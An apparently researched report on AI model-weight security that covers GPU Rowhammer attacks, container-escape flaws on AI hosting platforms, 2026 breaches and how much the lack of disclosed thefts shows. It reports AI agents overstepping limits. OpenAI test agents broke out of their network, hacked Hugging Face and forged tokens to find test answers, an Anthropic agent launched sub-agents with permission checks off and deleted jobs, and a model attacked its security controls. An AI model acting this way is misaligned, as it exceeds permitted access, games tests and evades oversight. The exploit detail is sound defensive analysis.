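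Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics processor. They flipped eight bits across four sections of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. By corrupting the weights of other programs' models, they reduced the models' accuracy by up to 80 per cent. They could not copy the weights with this method.

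*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can read weights as well as damage them. The researchers flipped a bit in the table that records which parts of GPU memory each program may use, which gave their own program access to all of it. Finding a usable bit took about three hours, and the attack itself took less than 20 seconds. They then copied the weights of open language models, about 16 gigabytes each, from another program on the same GPU in roughly a minute and a half. The copies were good enough to identify a model's family, but the researchers left rebuilding a working model to future work.

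They could also sabotage a model without changing its weights, so a check on the weights would find nothing wrong. Changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition models, which had ranged from 57 to 80 per cent, to about 0.1 per cent.

*GPUBreach* assumes that the card's error correction is off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. It uses about 6 per cent of the memory and reduces speed by up to 10 per cent. The researchers found two cloud providers that left it off by default on cards of this type. NVIDIA advised turning it on.

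Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that this advice is not sufficient. They hammered the target rows much harder than earlier attacks had, causing enough bit flips that some blocks had two or three at once. On an A6000 with error correction on, they recorded 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it "repaired" wrongly without detecting the mistake. They used each kind of error to take control of the host computer. The GPU shuts down within about 10 milliseconds of a detected error, so the attack using detected errors worked only where the host had not restricted which parts of main memory the GPU could reach. The attack using the undetected error worked even with that restriction.

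The search for suitable bits took four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The researchers ran it on a machine with a single user and did not report copying a model.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | Demonstrated effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer*, 2025 | A6000 | 16 | Weights corrupted |
| *GPUBreach*, 2026 | A6000 | 45 | Weights copied, library code altered |
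| *GPUThor*, 2026 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | About 73,000 to 378,000 | None reported, but full access to GPU memory with error correction on |

Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also reached the host's main memory from the GPU. Both worked only when the host's restriction on the GPU's memory access was off, which is the default according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

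The vendors' responses were modest. NVIDIA said after *GPUBreach* that it might update its security notice. Google paid the researchers $600. heise online's *GPUBreach* contrasts this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. The *GPUThor* team informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a notice.

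Customers are exposed when a provider lets several of them run code on one of these cards. The attack in *GPUBreach* works when containers take turns on a GPU or use it simultaneously through NVIDIA's sharing service. The paper does not establish whether it also works when the hardware divides the GPU into fixed partitions or when confidential computing is on. Customers cannot always protect themselves. Three of the four cards in *GPUThor* were rented from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn on error correction.

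These attacks have not yet been shown to work on the GPUs that large data centres use for the biggest models. Most of those GPUs use a different type of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues caused no flips on the HBM cards they tested. The A6000 also has only about 47 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights would need more than 20 such cards, and an attacker on one card would get only a small fraction of the weights. But the result for HBM could change. On the A6000, the number of flips per gigabyte rose about 7,000-fold between July 2025 and September 2026 because researchers found better ways to hammer the same hardware. *GPUBreach* cites a notice in which NVIDIA warns that several newer generations of its GPUs may be susceptible.

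### Do extra layers make these flaws harmless?

A large cloud company could reply that a vulnerable component does not make its service vulnerable, because it puts further layers of isolation beneath the container. This is a good reply for the toolkit flaws. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, and the two deployments above show how much difference one makes.

An isolation layer has to enclose the vulnerable software to contain an attack on it. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 toolkit flaw also affected gVisor, Google's widely used sandbox for containers. The toolkit ran on the host, outside the sandbox, so a malicious image could still give the container access to the host's files. Taking full control of the host was harder, and Wiz's method needed changes to work on some systems. A virtual machine is more effective against this flaw because the toolkit runs inside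 it.

Outsiders rarely know which services the large clouds protect this way. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* links to a security bulletin from AWS, so Amazon considered the toolkit flaw relevant to its services or customers. The bulletin's existence does not mean one AWS customer could have reached another. Wiz's statement that several cloud providers were exploitable suggests such access was possible at some of them, but it does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any of the largest were included.

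Extra layers of isolation also do little against the flaws in inference servers, because these let an attacker take over the program that holds the weights. Running that program in a virtual machine would protect other tenants' models, but not the one it holds. A company mainly worried about its own model would benefit more from installing security updates promptly, restricting the server to the kinds of input it needs, and limiting what can leave the machine.

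## What do the intrusions of 2026 add?

Security researchers stop once they have shown that a break-in is possible, so they inferred much of what they reported about other customers' models. Several intruders in 2026 went further. The best documented were AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a long series of actions by itself. They got into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was testing them. They took a route similar to the one Wiz had used two years earlier, but they also copied customers' private files, which Wiz did not report doing.

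### From one dataset to several clusters

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and had given the agents no direct access to the internet. The agents found a way to reach the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions to their tasks, and tried to get them.

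Hugging Face runs programs that read the datasets its customers upload, for example to display the first few rows. The agents uploaded a dataset that made one of these programs run their commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, reports that the intruder then took control of the machine the program ran on, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset workers and took less than 13 hours to get from the first worker to administrator-level access in more than one cluster.

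OpenAI and Hugging Face first gave different accounts of the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that OpenAI blamed stolen credentials and an unknown vulnerability, while Hugging Face blamed a malicious dataset. According to OpenAI's full report, the agents used both login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and flaws in the dataset processing.

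The weakness was similar to the one Wiz had used in 2024, with a dataset in place of a model file.

At the next step, the agents could still get a machine's credentials from its metadata service, as Wiz had done. But when one agent used them to ask for the wider listings and secrets that Wiz had obtained, the cluster denied the request. Hugging Face had apparently limited what these credentials could do, at least on those workers, without blocking access to the credentials themselves.

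The agents got further with a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With it, they could see about 54 connected clusters. They obtained administrator-equivalent access to one and started a highly privileged container in another. Separate clusters, which AWS describes as the only strong boundary between tenants, therefore provide that boundary only if no credential stored in one cluster opens the others.

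The attack was also unusually persistent. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of them failures, over four and a half days (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A human team would probably have given up on many of those attempts or never made them. Platforms can no longer assume that attackers will miss an obscure mistake because it is tedious to find.

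### Five datasets, and no models

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. According to the summary, the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, all with names and files that suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories.

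Other counts are lower or less complete. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, mentions three partial datasets in a post-mortem it compiled with Hugging Face's help, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). OpenAI gives no total but describes several items, including a 16-megabyte private archive and a 731-megabyte private file.

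The larger file is the most relevant to model weights. The agents downloaded it from a user's account with an access token they had forged using signing material stolen from Hugging Face. An intruder therefore read a customer's private file without that customer's credentials, which Wiz had only inferred was possible in 2024. The file was large enough that it could have been an adapter, but it was less than a twentieth the size of the 16-gigabyte private model described earlier. OpenAI does not say whether the same forged token would have given access to private models.

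The agents were searching for test answers and took files that looked like them. They left customers' models alone, but this is only weak evidence that they could not have read those models. A thief with the same access who wanted weights would have searched for different files.

The count of five is better supported than most companies' statements after a break-in, because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from a machine they had used outside its network and matched them with its platform's records. OpenAI later investigated from its own side. But the count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding "no bulk extraction" in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken.

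He makes a similar point about tampering. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. But the agents had some write access. They modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change, which never reached the live software.

### OpenAI's research environment

OpenAI says that agents also gained administrator access in its own research environment, and that this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. It reports no effect on customer data or on the function or availability of its products.

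A research environment is used for training experiments and tests, not for serving customers, and OpenAI says the agents in this one lacked the safeguards it applies to its commercial models. The episode is therefore poor evidence about what a customer could reach by sending requests to ChatGPT. It is more relevant to RAND's point that a developer has to protect weights during research as well as during serving. OpenAI does not mention model weights in its statement about what was unaffected, and it does not say in its report whether the agents could have copied any.

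### Modal: a customer's container taken over

The agents also needed a machine on the open internet to work from, and they found one on Modal, a cloud service that runs customers' programs on demand. A Modal customer had put a CyberGym application online without requiring a login, and on 9 July the agents took full control of the container it ran in. They used the container to relay traffic and run commands for the rest of the attack.

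Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Forlini reports that Hugging Face revised its own account to make this clear, and OpenAI also says the agents stayed inside that one customer's container. This was a break-in on a shared platform in which the intruders did not cross from one customer to another. The same agents that broke out of containers at Hugging Face had administrator rights inside a container at Modal for days, but no account describes them reaching another Modal customer.

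That counts in favour of Modal's isolation, but how much it counts depends on whether the agents tried to get past it. None of the three companies describes an attempt. A relay needs only an internet connection, so the agents had little reason to look for other customers.

Good isolation also did not protect the customer whose application was open. If that container had held private weights, the agents could have copied them. A company choosing a host has to ask how the platform isolates customers and also check what its own staff have left reachable, which no platform can fully do for it.

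### Has anyone stolen weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025. This is compatible with RAND's count of one or two irreversible leaks if "theft" excludes leaks by people who had received the weights legitimately.

The nearest thing to a theft since then occurred at Fireworks, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches in October 2026. A criminal group carried out the first. In the second, intruders attacked an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines. The breaches exposed billing records, secrets, datasets and other AI-related data.

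UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, states that the attackers in the first breach used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into customer accounts and in some cases gained access to "partially created artificial intelligence models". These were presumably models still in training, which would consist of weights. If so, this is the first public case in which criminals reached customers' weights on a hosting platform. The account is second-hand, though, and does not establish that the attackers copied the models or that any copies were usable. By this account, the attackers did not need a container escape.

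Intruders also broke into several leading developers in 2026, but no public account reports that they took weights. In May, a group called TeamPCP offered about five gigabytes of what it described as internal repositories and source code from the French developer Mistral for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists training data as well. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it had not affected its hosted services, user data or research environments. Five gigabytes would hold about 2.5 billion weights at two bytes each, so the files could not have included one of the largest models.

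Security companies carried out two other intrusions. In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. In October, a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and read salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which relies on The Washington Post for the second case, reports Anthropic's statement that nobody reached its code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Both companies have a stake in the story, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, but they agree that Cathedral came in through software for sales and personnel. Cathedral may have stopped short of the weights because Anthropic guards them better, or because it was not trying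 to take them.

Some companies copy models through distillation, which does not require access to the weights. They send a model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities but not the model itself, and isolating tenants does not prevent it. It also gives competitors an alternative to stealing weights, which may be one reason public cases of theft are so scarce.

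### How much can the silence show?

The lack of known thefts is good evidence that nobody has broken into a developer, copied a frontier model and published it, because a freely available copy would soon attract attention. The leaks that RAND counted became public knowledge. Thieves who want to sell or extort also tend to advertise, as TeamPCP did.

It is much weaker evidence about thieves who keep quiet. A government that stole a frontier model for its own use would have every reason to hide the fact, and the owner would still have the original. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that at least one secret theft has happened, and let d be the probability that it would have become public by now. If no theft has become public, the probability that one happened is

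p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20 per cent. If half of such thefts would come to light, the silence lowers the figure to about 11 per cent. If only one in ten would, the figure falls only to about 18 per cent. Both values of d are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one.

The intrusions of 2026 suggest that d may be low. Attackers stole prompts for months from three companies that run models for others before researchers caught the theft, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents in an ExploitGym run. Staff investigated and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected and contained the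 intrusion itself within days of its start.

Theft by an insider may be even harder to notice, because employees can copy files using permissions they are supposed to have. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the matter describe staff warnings that controls were lax enough for foreign governments to learn about OpenAI's technology with relative ease. They meant technical information in general and did not allege that anyone had taken weights. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

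The record also does not show how many attackers have tried to steal frontier weights. The absence of recorded thefts would show that the defences are good if many capable groups had tried and failed, but it shows little if almost nobody has tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes security as uneven across the industry and possibly insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It also notes that some developers have made no public commitments, and it does not treat the absence of cases as reassuring.

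The lack of public reports is even weaker evidence about adapters, which are easier to move unnoticed than frontier weights. Few people outside the company that trained an adapter would recognise a stolen copy. Fireworks notified its affected customers directly, so a platform and its customer may both know about a stolen adapter without the theft becoming public.

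## How representative are the platforms that have been tested?

Three research groups produced all six platform reports from 2024 and 2026, and one of those groups, Wiz, produced three of the reports. Wiz also found both flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit. Much of what outsiders know about isolation on AI platforms therefore depends on which targets Wiz picked and which results it chose to publish.

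### How the researchers chose their targets

The tested platforms are not a random sample. Wiz's research team specialises in isolation flaws in cloud services, and it turned to AI platforms because it expected them to be more vulnerable than other services. Wiz writes in its Hugging Face report that it had encountered Amazon's Kubernetes service so often that it had written a playbook of common mistakes, which it then followed. A team with such a playbook will do best on platforms that use the same service, as Hugging Face did. A company with unusual in-house systems would be a harder target and would probably appear less often in published reports, even if it were no safer.

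It is unclear what terms Wiz worked under. Wiz writes that it "partnered" with AI companies, and its newsletter, *Crying Out Cloud* (2024), calls the Hugging Face work a security audit. SoS-VO's *Critical Flaw in AI Platform Exposes Proprietary Data* also attributes the Replicate finding to a series of partnerships. But nickstenning and colleagues at Replicate describe receiving a report and discussing it with Wiz about two weeks later, which sounds more like an unsolicited finding. At SAP, Wiz started as an ordinary customer. None of these accounts specifies what the researchers had permission to access.

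Permission affects which platforms are in the sample. If Wiz tested only companies that agreed to it, those that refused are missing. If it tested without an agreement, it had to be careful about the law. Hugging Face tells researchers to report flaws through the appropriate channels "to avoid potential legal liability", and they have to ask to join its reward programme. Researchers without an agreement have good reason to stop early, which may help explain why the reports contain so many inferences about other customers' models.

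The sample does include some very large companies. Unit 42 examined Google's Vertex AI, and Microsoft (2024) fixed several flaws in Azure Machine Learning, its platform for training and running models, after reports from Wiz and another security firm. In June 2024 the security company Tenable reported a flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's service for building chatbots. According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, an attacker could get a credential from the metadata service, much as Wiz had at Hugging Face, and use it to read and change an internal Microsoft database behind a firewall. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Outside AI hosting, Wiz had found a way to read other customers' databases in Azure's PostgreSQL service.

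Large companies therefore make some of the same mistakes as small ones. But none of these reports describes an attempt to access the weights of a frontier model. Wiz's list of AI targets, in the slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, includes one company known mainly for its own large models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Wiz found exposed information there that included users' chats.

### How many platforms did Wiz try?

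Wiz's descriptions of its sample do not establish how many platforms it tested. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that Wiz spent a year researching three platforms and broke into all of them. Wiz's SAP report from the same summer mentions "reviewing several leading AI services", and its first report on the toolkit flaw lists "Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP AI Core, and others". Wiz does not name the others or say whether it broke into them. They may have withstood the attempt, Wiz may have broken in and kept quiet at their request, or it may have examined them only briefly.

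Laliberte and Nachreiner (2024), two employees of the security company WatchGuard, discussed Wiz's 2024 conference talk in their podcast episode *BlackHat 2024 Day 1 Recap*. They likewise recount three successes and mention no platform that withstood Wiz's attacks. Wiz does report setbacks within its successful attacks, such as finding that applications on Hugging Face's Spaces were well isolated. If every route at Hugging Face had ended that way, Wiz would have had much less to write about and might not have published a report at all.

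The 2024 toolkit flaw allowed something closer to a survey, because Wiz could run the same exploit against many providers. In the abstract for its 2025 Black Hat talk, Wiz claims to have tested "all major AI platforms" and found every one susceptible. It could prove access to other tenants' data only "in some cases", and the abstract does not list the platforms.

In a related talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) ran the exploit from an ordinary customer's workload on Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate. The impact on one provider was minor. On another, the researchers moved through internal systems until the defenders noticed, and on the third they took over the whole service. An apparently machine-written summary of the talk identifies Azure as the provider with minor impact, where the researchers reached no other tenant, and DigitalOcean as the one they took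 over. It is also the only source for the number of cloud providers Wiz compromised, "more than 10". Both the identifications and the count need confirmation from Wiz.

In a later version of the talk, Ben-Sasson and Ohfeld (2026) attribute the different outcomes to the providers' architecture and security practices. This is the best evidence that a result from one platform does not necessarily hold on another. Nearly every provider fails if the measure is container escapes, but we cannot calculate a rate of tenant escapes from these three cases, because Wiz seems to have picked them for their contrast.

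### What three successes out of three can show

Suppose that Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP were the only platforms Wiz tried in its first round of research. Let θ be the share of similar platforms that a team like Wiz's would break into. A person with no opinion beforehand might treat every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes in n independent attempts, the expected value of θ is

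(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Three successes in three attempts give an estimate of 4/5, or 80 per cent. The probability that θ is below L is now L⁴, which equals 0.05 when L is about 0.47, so there is a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is above 47 per cent. Three cases are enough to make it unlikely that such platforms rarely break, as long as the count is complete.

Now suppose Wiz also tried seven similar platforms, failed on all of them and published nothing. Three successes in ten attempts give 4/12, or 33 per cent, and the lower bound drops to about 14 per cent. The seven failures are invented, but even a few would matter:

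| Unpublished failures | Expected break rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 33% |

For a company about to upload its only valuable model to a shared platform, the difference between the top and bottom rows matters less than it seems, because even a one-in-three chance that a skilled team could break in is far too high. The difference matters much more to someone arguing from these cases that AI companies in general cannot isolate their customers.

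The 80 and 33 per cent figures also apply only to platforms like the three tested, which all ran strangers' code in containers on shared clusters. The formula assumes that the attempts were independent, but the same team, with the same habits, tested each platform. Both figures describe the platforms before they made repairs.

### Do the researchers' commercial interests matter?

Wiz sells cloud-security products, and its research advertises them. Hugging Face adopted the products after the break-in, and Wiz's detailed report on the toolkit flaw includes instructions for finding vulnerable machines with its software. The team also won $30,000 at the Pwn2Own contest for the second toolkit flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. Wiz, the most active tester of AI platforms, is owned by Google, according to The Hacker News (2025),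 and Google runs one of the largest clouds and develops frontier models. However, if the summary of the three-provider talk is right, Azure, a competitor of Google's, did best of the three.

These interests give little reason to doubt the individual flaws. Hugging Face acknowledged "shortcomings of our sandboxed compute environments", Replicate's staff explained their own mistake in detail, and SAP credited Wiz on its website. These companies had nothing to gain by admitting to flaws that did not exist. But each company confirmed only what Wiz had found on that company's systems, and none vouched for Wiz's broader claim that the problems are "not unique to Hugging Face".

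The incentive to impress shows more clearly in how the researchers describe their access. Ben-Sasson told TechTarget that they had "accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", including models. The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024) lists private models and weights among the data they gained access to. In its technical reports, Wiz claims only that an attacker with the same permissions could have taken such data. The two versions are compatible only if "accessed" means that the researchers could have opened the files, and the technical reports are the better guide.

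Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told TechTarget that if companies whose main business is AI hosting can fail this way, smaller companies are likely to be in a worse position. That is plausible, but it extends the findings only to companies with fewer resources than those tested, not to the largest developers, which have more.

Shared components and shared designs are better reasons to extend the findings to larger platforms. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 policy brief from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites research that traced similar flaws in separately developed cloud services to both causes. The brief also warns that newer, AI-focused cloud companies may have less mature security operations than established ones. A large developer may well have the same flaw as a small platform but limit the damage better, as Azure apparently did.

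### Why many cloud flaws never become public

Most counts of software flaws rely on CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The catalogue works well for software that customers install themselves, because they need to know when to update it, but a cloud provider can repair its own service for everybody at once. Microsoft (2022) explains that, under a rule introduced in 2019, a cloud flaw could receive a CVE number only if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve". A flaw in the isolation between customers would usually not have qualified if the provider found and fixed it by itself.

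Providers followed the same principle in what they told the public. TechBriefly (2025) quotes Microsoft's statement that cloud companies had "refrained from disclosing" flaws they had already fixed unless customers needed to do something. Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (June 2024) that it would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy later that year, with a tag for flaws that exist only in a hosted service (SecurityWeek, *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*).

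The new policies have revealed flaws that outsiders would probably have missed before. In 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* described a missing permission check that could have let one customer take over another's repositories in three data services: BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise. A July bulletin described a flaw in the KVM hypervisor that could let an attacker escape a virtual machine and compromise the physical host. The vulnerability tracker vuln.today lists a flaw in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a Google product for online shops. An attacker who knew another customer's project number could work out the names of that customer's storage locations and read or change the files in them. This flaw is much like the predictable names in Vertex AI's upload library.

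Some entries contain almost no detail. STAR Labs keeps a list of Azure flaws that includes one from May 2026 in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, with the maximum severity score of 10. The entry gives the product, the month and the type of flaw, "elevation of privilege", but a reader cannot tell whether an attacker could have reached another tenant, let alone a model.

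The Atlantic Council's brief identifies several remaining gaps in disclosure. Google and Microsoft promised CVE numbers only for critical flaws, and each provider decides what is critical. A flaw without a number cannot enter the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. That catalogue held 1,551 entries in March 2026. A federal review board had recommended fuller disclosure after investigating the 2023 break-in at Microsoft Exchange Online, but the government dissolved the board in early 2025.

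Reward programmes also produce a lot of knowledge that stays private. Google's programme for cloud flaws paid outside researchers about $3.6 million in a year, according to the brief, but providers are not required to publish what researchers find through such programmes. No one systematically checks whether a flaw found at one provider also exists at the others. An open database of cloud flaws is meant to fill part of this gap, but it is backed by Wiz and can list only flaws that are already public.

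The amount published about a company is a poor measure of its security. Google and Microsoft may have longer public records than their competitors partly because they disclose more. Wiz's reports on Hugging Face and SAP, and Replicate's own account, contain no CVE numbers for the platforms' flaws, so without these blog posts the public might never have heard of three of the best-known break-ins on AI platforms.

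Even flaws that do become public can take months to appear. Replicate's flaw became public about four months after Wiz reported it, and SAP's after nearly six months. Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented their comparison of three providers ten months after Wiz told NVIDIA about the toolkit flaw.

### What silence about a major developer shows

No published report describes a tenant escape that exposed the weights of a frontier model. How reassuring that is depends on what would have happened if a way in existed. Suppose a developer's serving stack contains a flaw that would let an ordinary customer reach other customers' data or the weights. Let t be the probability that independent researchers tested the relevant system, f the probability that they found the flaw if they tested, and p the probability that somebody published it if they found it. The probability that the public has heard nothing,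 despite the flaw, is

1 − t·f·p

With t at 0.2 and both f and p at 0.5, this comes to 0.95. The next step is the same as in the earlier calculation about secret thefts. For a person who thought beforehand that such a flaw was as likely as not, the probability of a flaw, given the silence, is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

Hearing nothing has moved this person's estimate from 50 per cent to about 49. Someone who started out confident in the developer's security would also barely change their estimate. The three inputs are guesses, but none is obviously too low. Public tests of these systems are scarce, an outsider may lack the time or access to find a subtle flaw, and a company that fixes one often has no duty to disclose it.

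Developers could make their silence more informative. The table keeps the starting point of 50 per cent and improves the inputs one after another.

| What the public knows | t | f | p | Probability of a flaw if none is reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about testing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49% |
| Independent researchers tested the system | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% |
| They also publish whatever they find | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
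| The test was also very thorough | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9% |

To raise t, a developer would have to name the outside testers, give the test dates and state which systems they attacked. A test of the public website or the office network would not count. Evidence for f would include how long the testers worked, what access they started with and whether they could read the source code. The developer could also plant a few flaws in a test copy of the system and report how many the testers found. For p, the developer would have to commit before the test to publishing the results, including failed attacks and flaws rated below critical, and to a deadline for lifting any embargo.

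Wiz could just as easily improve the estimate of the break rate by publishing a list of every AI platform it has tried to break into, with the date, the effort spent and how far it got. It could leave out the names of platforms that objected, since the rate depends only on the counts. To judge whether that rate applies to a particular developer, a reader would also need to know how each platform separated its tenants.

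## How do frontier developers' serving stacks differ from the platforms that were broken?

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic serve their own models. Their customers send text, images and documents, but do not choose the program that loads the weights. Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP let Wiz run its own program on their platforms from the start. To run code on a frontier developer's service, a customer who only sends prompts would first need a flaw in the software that reads the request, such as the video flaw in vLLM, or a feature that runs code on the customer's behalf.

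Developers also have more to lose from a single failure. An intruder on a shared platform gets whichever private models the intruder's credentials give access to, while a developer runs many copies of a few very valuable models, and a thief needs only one copy. Separating customers from one another protects their prompts and files, but it protects the weights only if the developer also separates customers' work from the machines that hold the model.

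### Where outside code and files still enter

Many AI services let the model write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The serving stack sends the program to a sandbox as text, and the sandbox returns the output as text. The sandbox needs neither a GPU nor the weights, so a developer can put it on separate machines with no route to the model. An attacker who escaped from a sandbox isolated this way might find other users' spreadsheets, but would still have to cross into another network to reach the weights. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the container that ran Wiz's code also loaded the model.

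The sandbox also has to contain the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before Astra's release, describes tests in which the model broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain administrator access from an ordinary user account. OpenAI says it trained Astra to respect restrictions. In one test, models could attack the security infrastructure around them instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own measurements of what Astra chose to do. A sandbox for such a model should hold even when the model, or a user who has manipulated it, tries to get out.

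Fine-tuning exposes less than the custom training jobs on Vertex AI did if customers supply only examples and the developer's own program does the training. Customers then contribute no code, although a bug in the program that reads their examples could still let an attacker in. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as the most capable base for fine-tuned models and describes the use of those models as limited. Haiku was not powerful enough to need ASL-3 protections, the stricter of Anthropic's two sets of safeguards, whereas Anthropic's best model at the time, Opus 4.6, did need them. An intruder in the fine-tuning service would therefore have found a less valuable model, unless the same machines or credentials also gave access to Opus.

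Image and video decoding is the most worrying of these entry points because a decoder has to interpret complicated files from strangers. In the vLLM case, the program that decoded the video also held the model. A developer can avoid this by decoding files on a separate machine and sending only plain pixel values to the GPU servers. An attacker who took over the decoder would then control a machine without weights. In its list of controls, Anthropic includes network segmentation, which keeps systems of different sensitivity apart, but does not specify where decoding or code tools run. Anthropic has a reason to withhold this information, since it would also help attackers, but without it outsiders cannot judge how well the weights are protected from a malicious video.

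### Which causes of the platform breaks carry over?

The risk from customer code applies least to frontier developers, since that code has no reason to run on the machines that run the model. But developers now run a lot of code written by their own AI agents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, describes an incident on a cluster with "very sensitive resources". An employee gave an agent an open-ended task there, and outdated instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the agents, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

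Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, reports that the company has extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. OpenAI's agents had likewise gained administrator access in its research environment. Code that runs with an employee's permissions may now be more dangerous to a developer than code from a customer.

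Broad credentials are almost as much of a problem for frontier developers as they were for the platforms that were broken. Any server that loads a model must be able to fetch its weights, usually without a person's approval. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and makes privileged users log in again every hour. These rules limit what a thief can do with one employee's account, but they do little against someone who has taken over a server that fetches weights automatically. Anthropic also rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, which stops a thief from using a stolen credential on his own computer, but he might still be able to use it from the server he stole it from.

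An excessive credential does not always lead to the weights, however. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key to its models. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company acted on an outside tip. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes and says nobody took weights. The key gave far more access than the contractors needed, as the credentials at Hugging Face had, but it only reached a service that returns answers, while Wiz's credentials at Hugging Face worked on the cluster itself.

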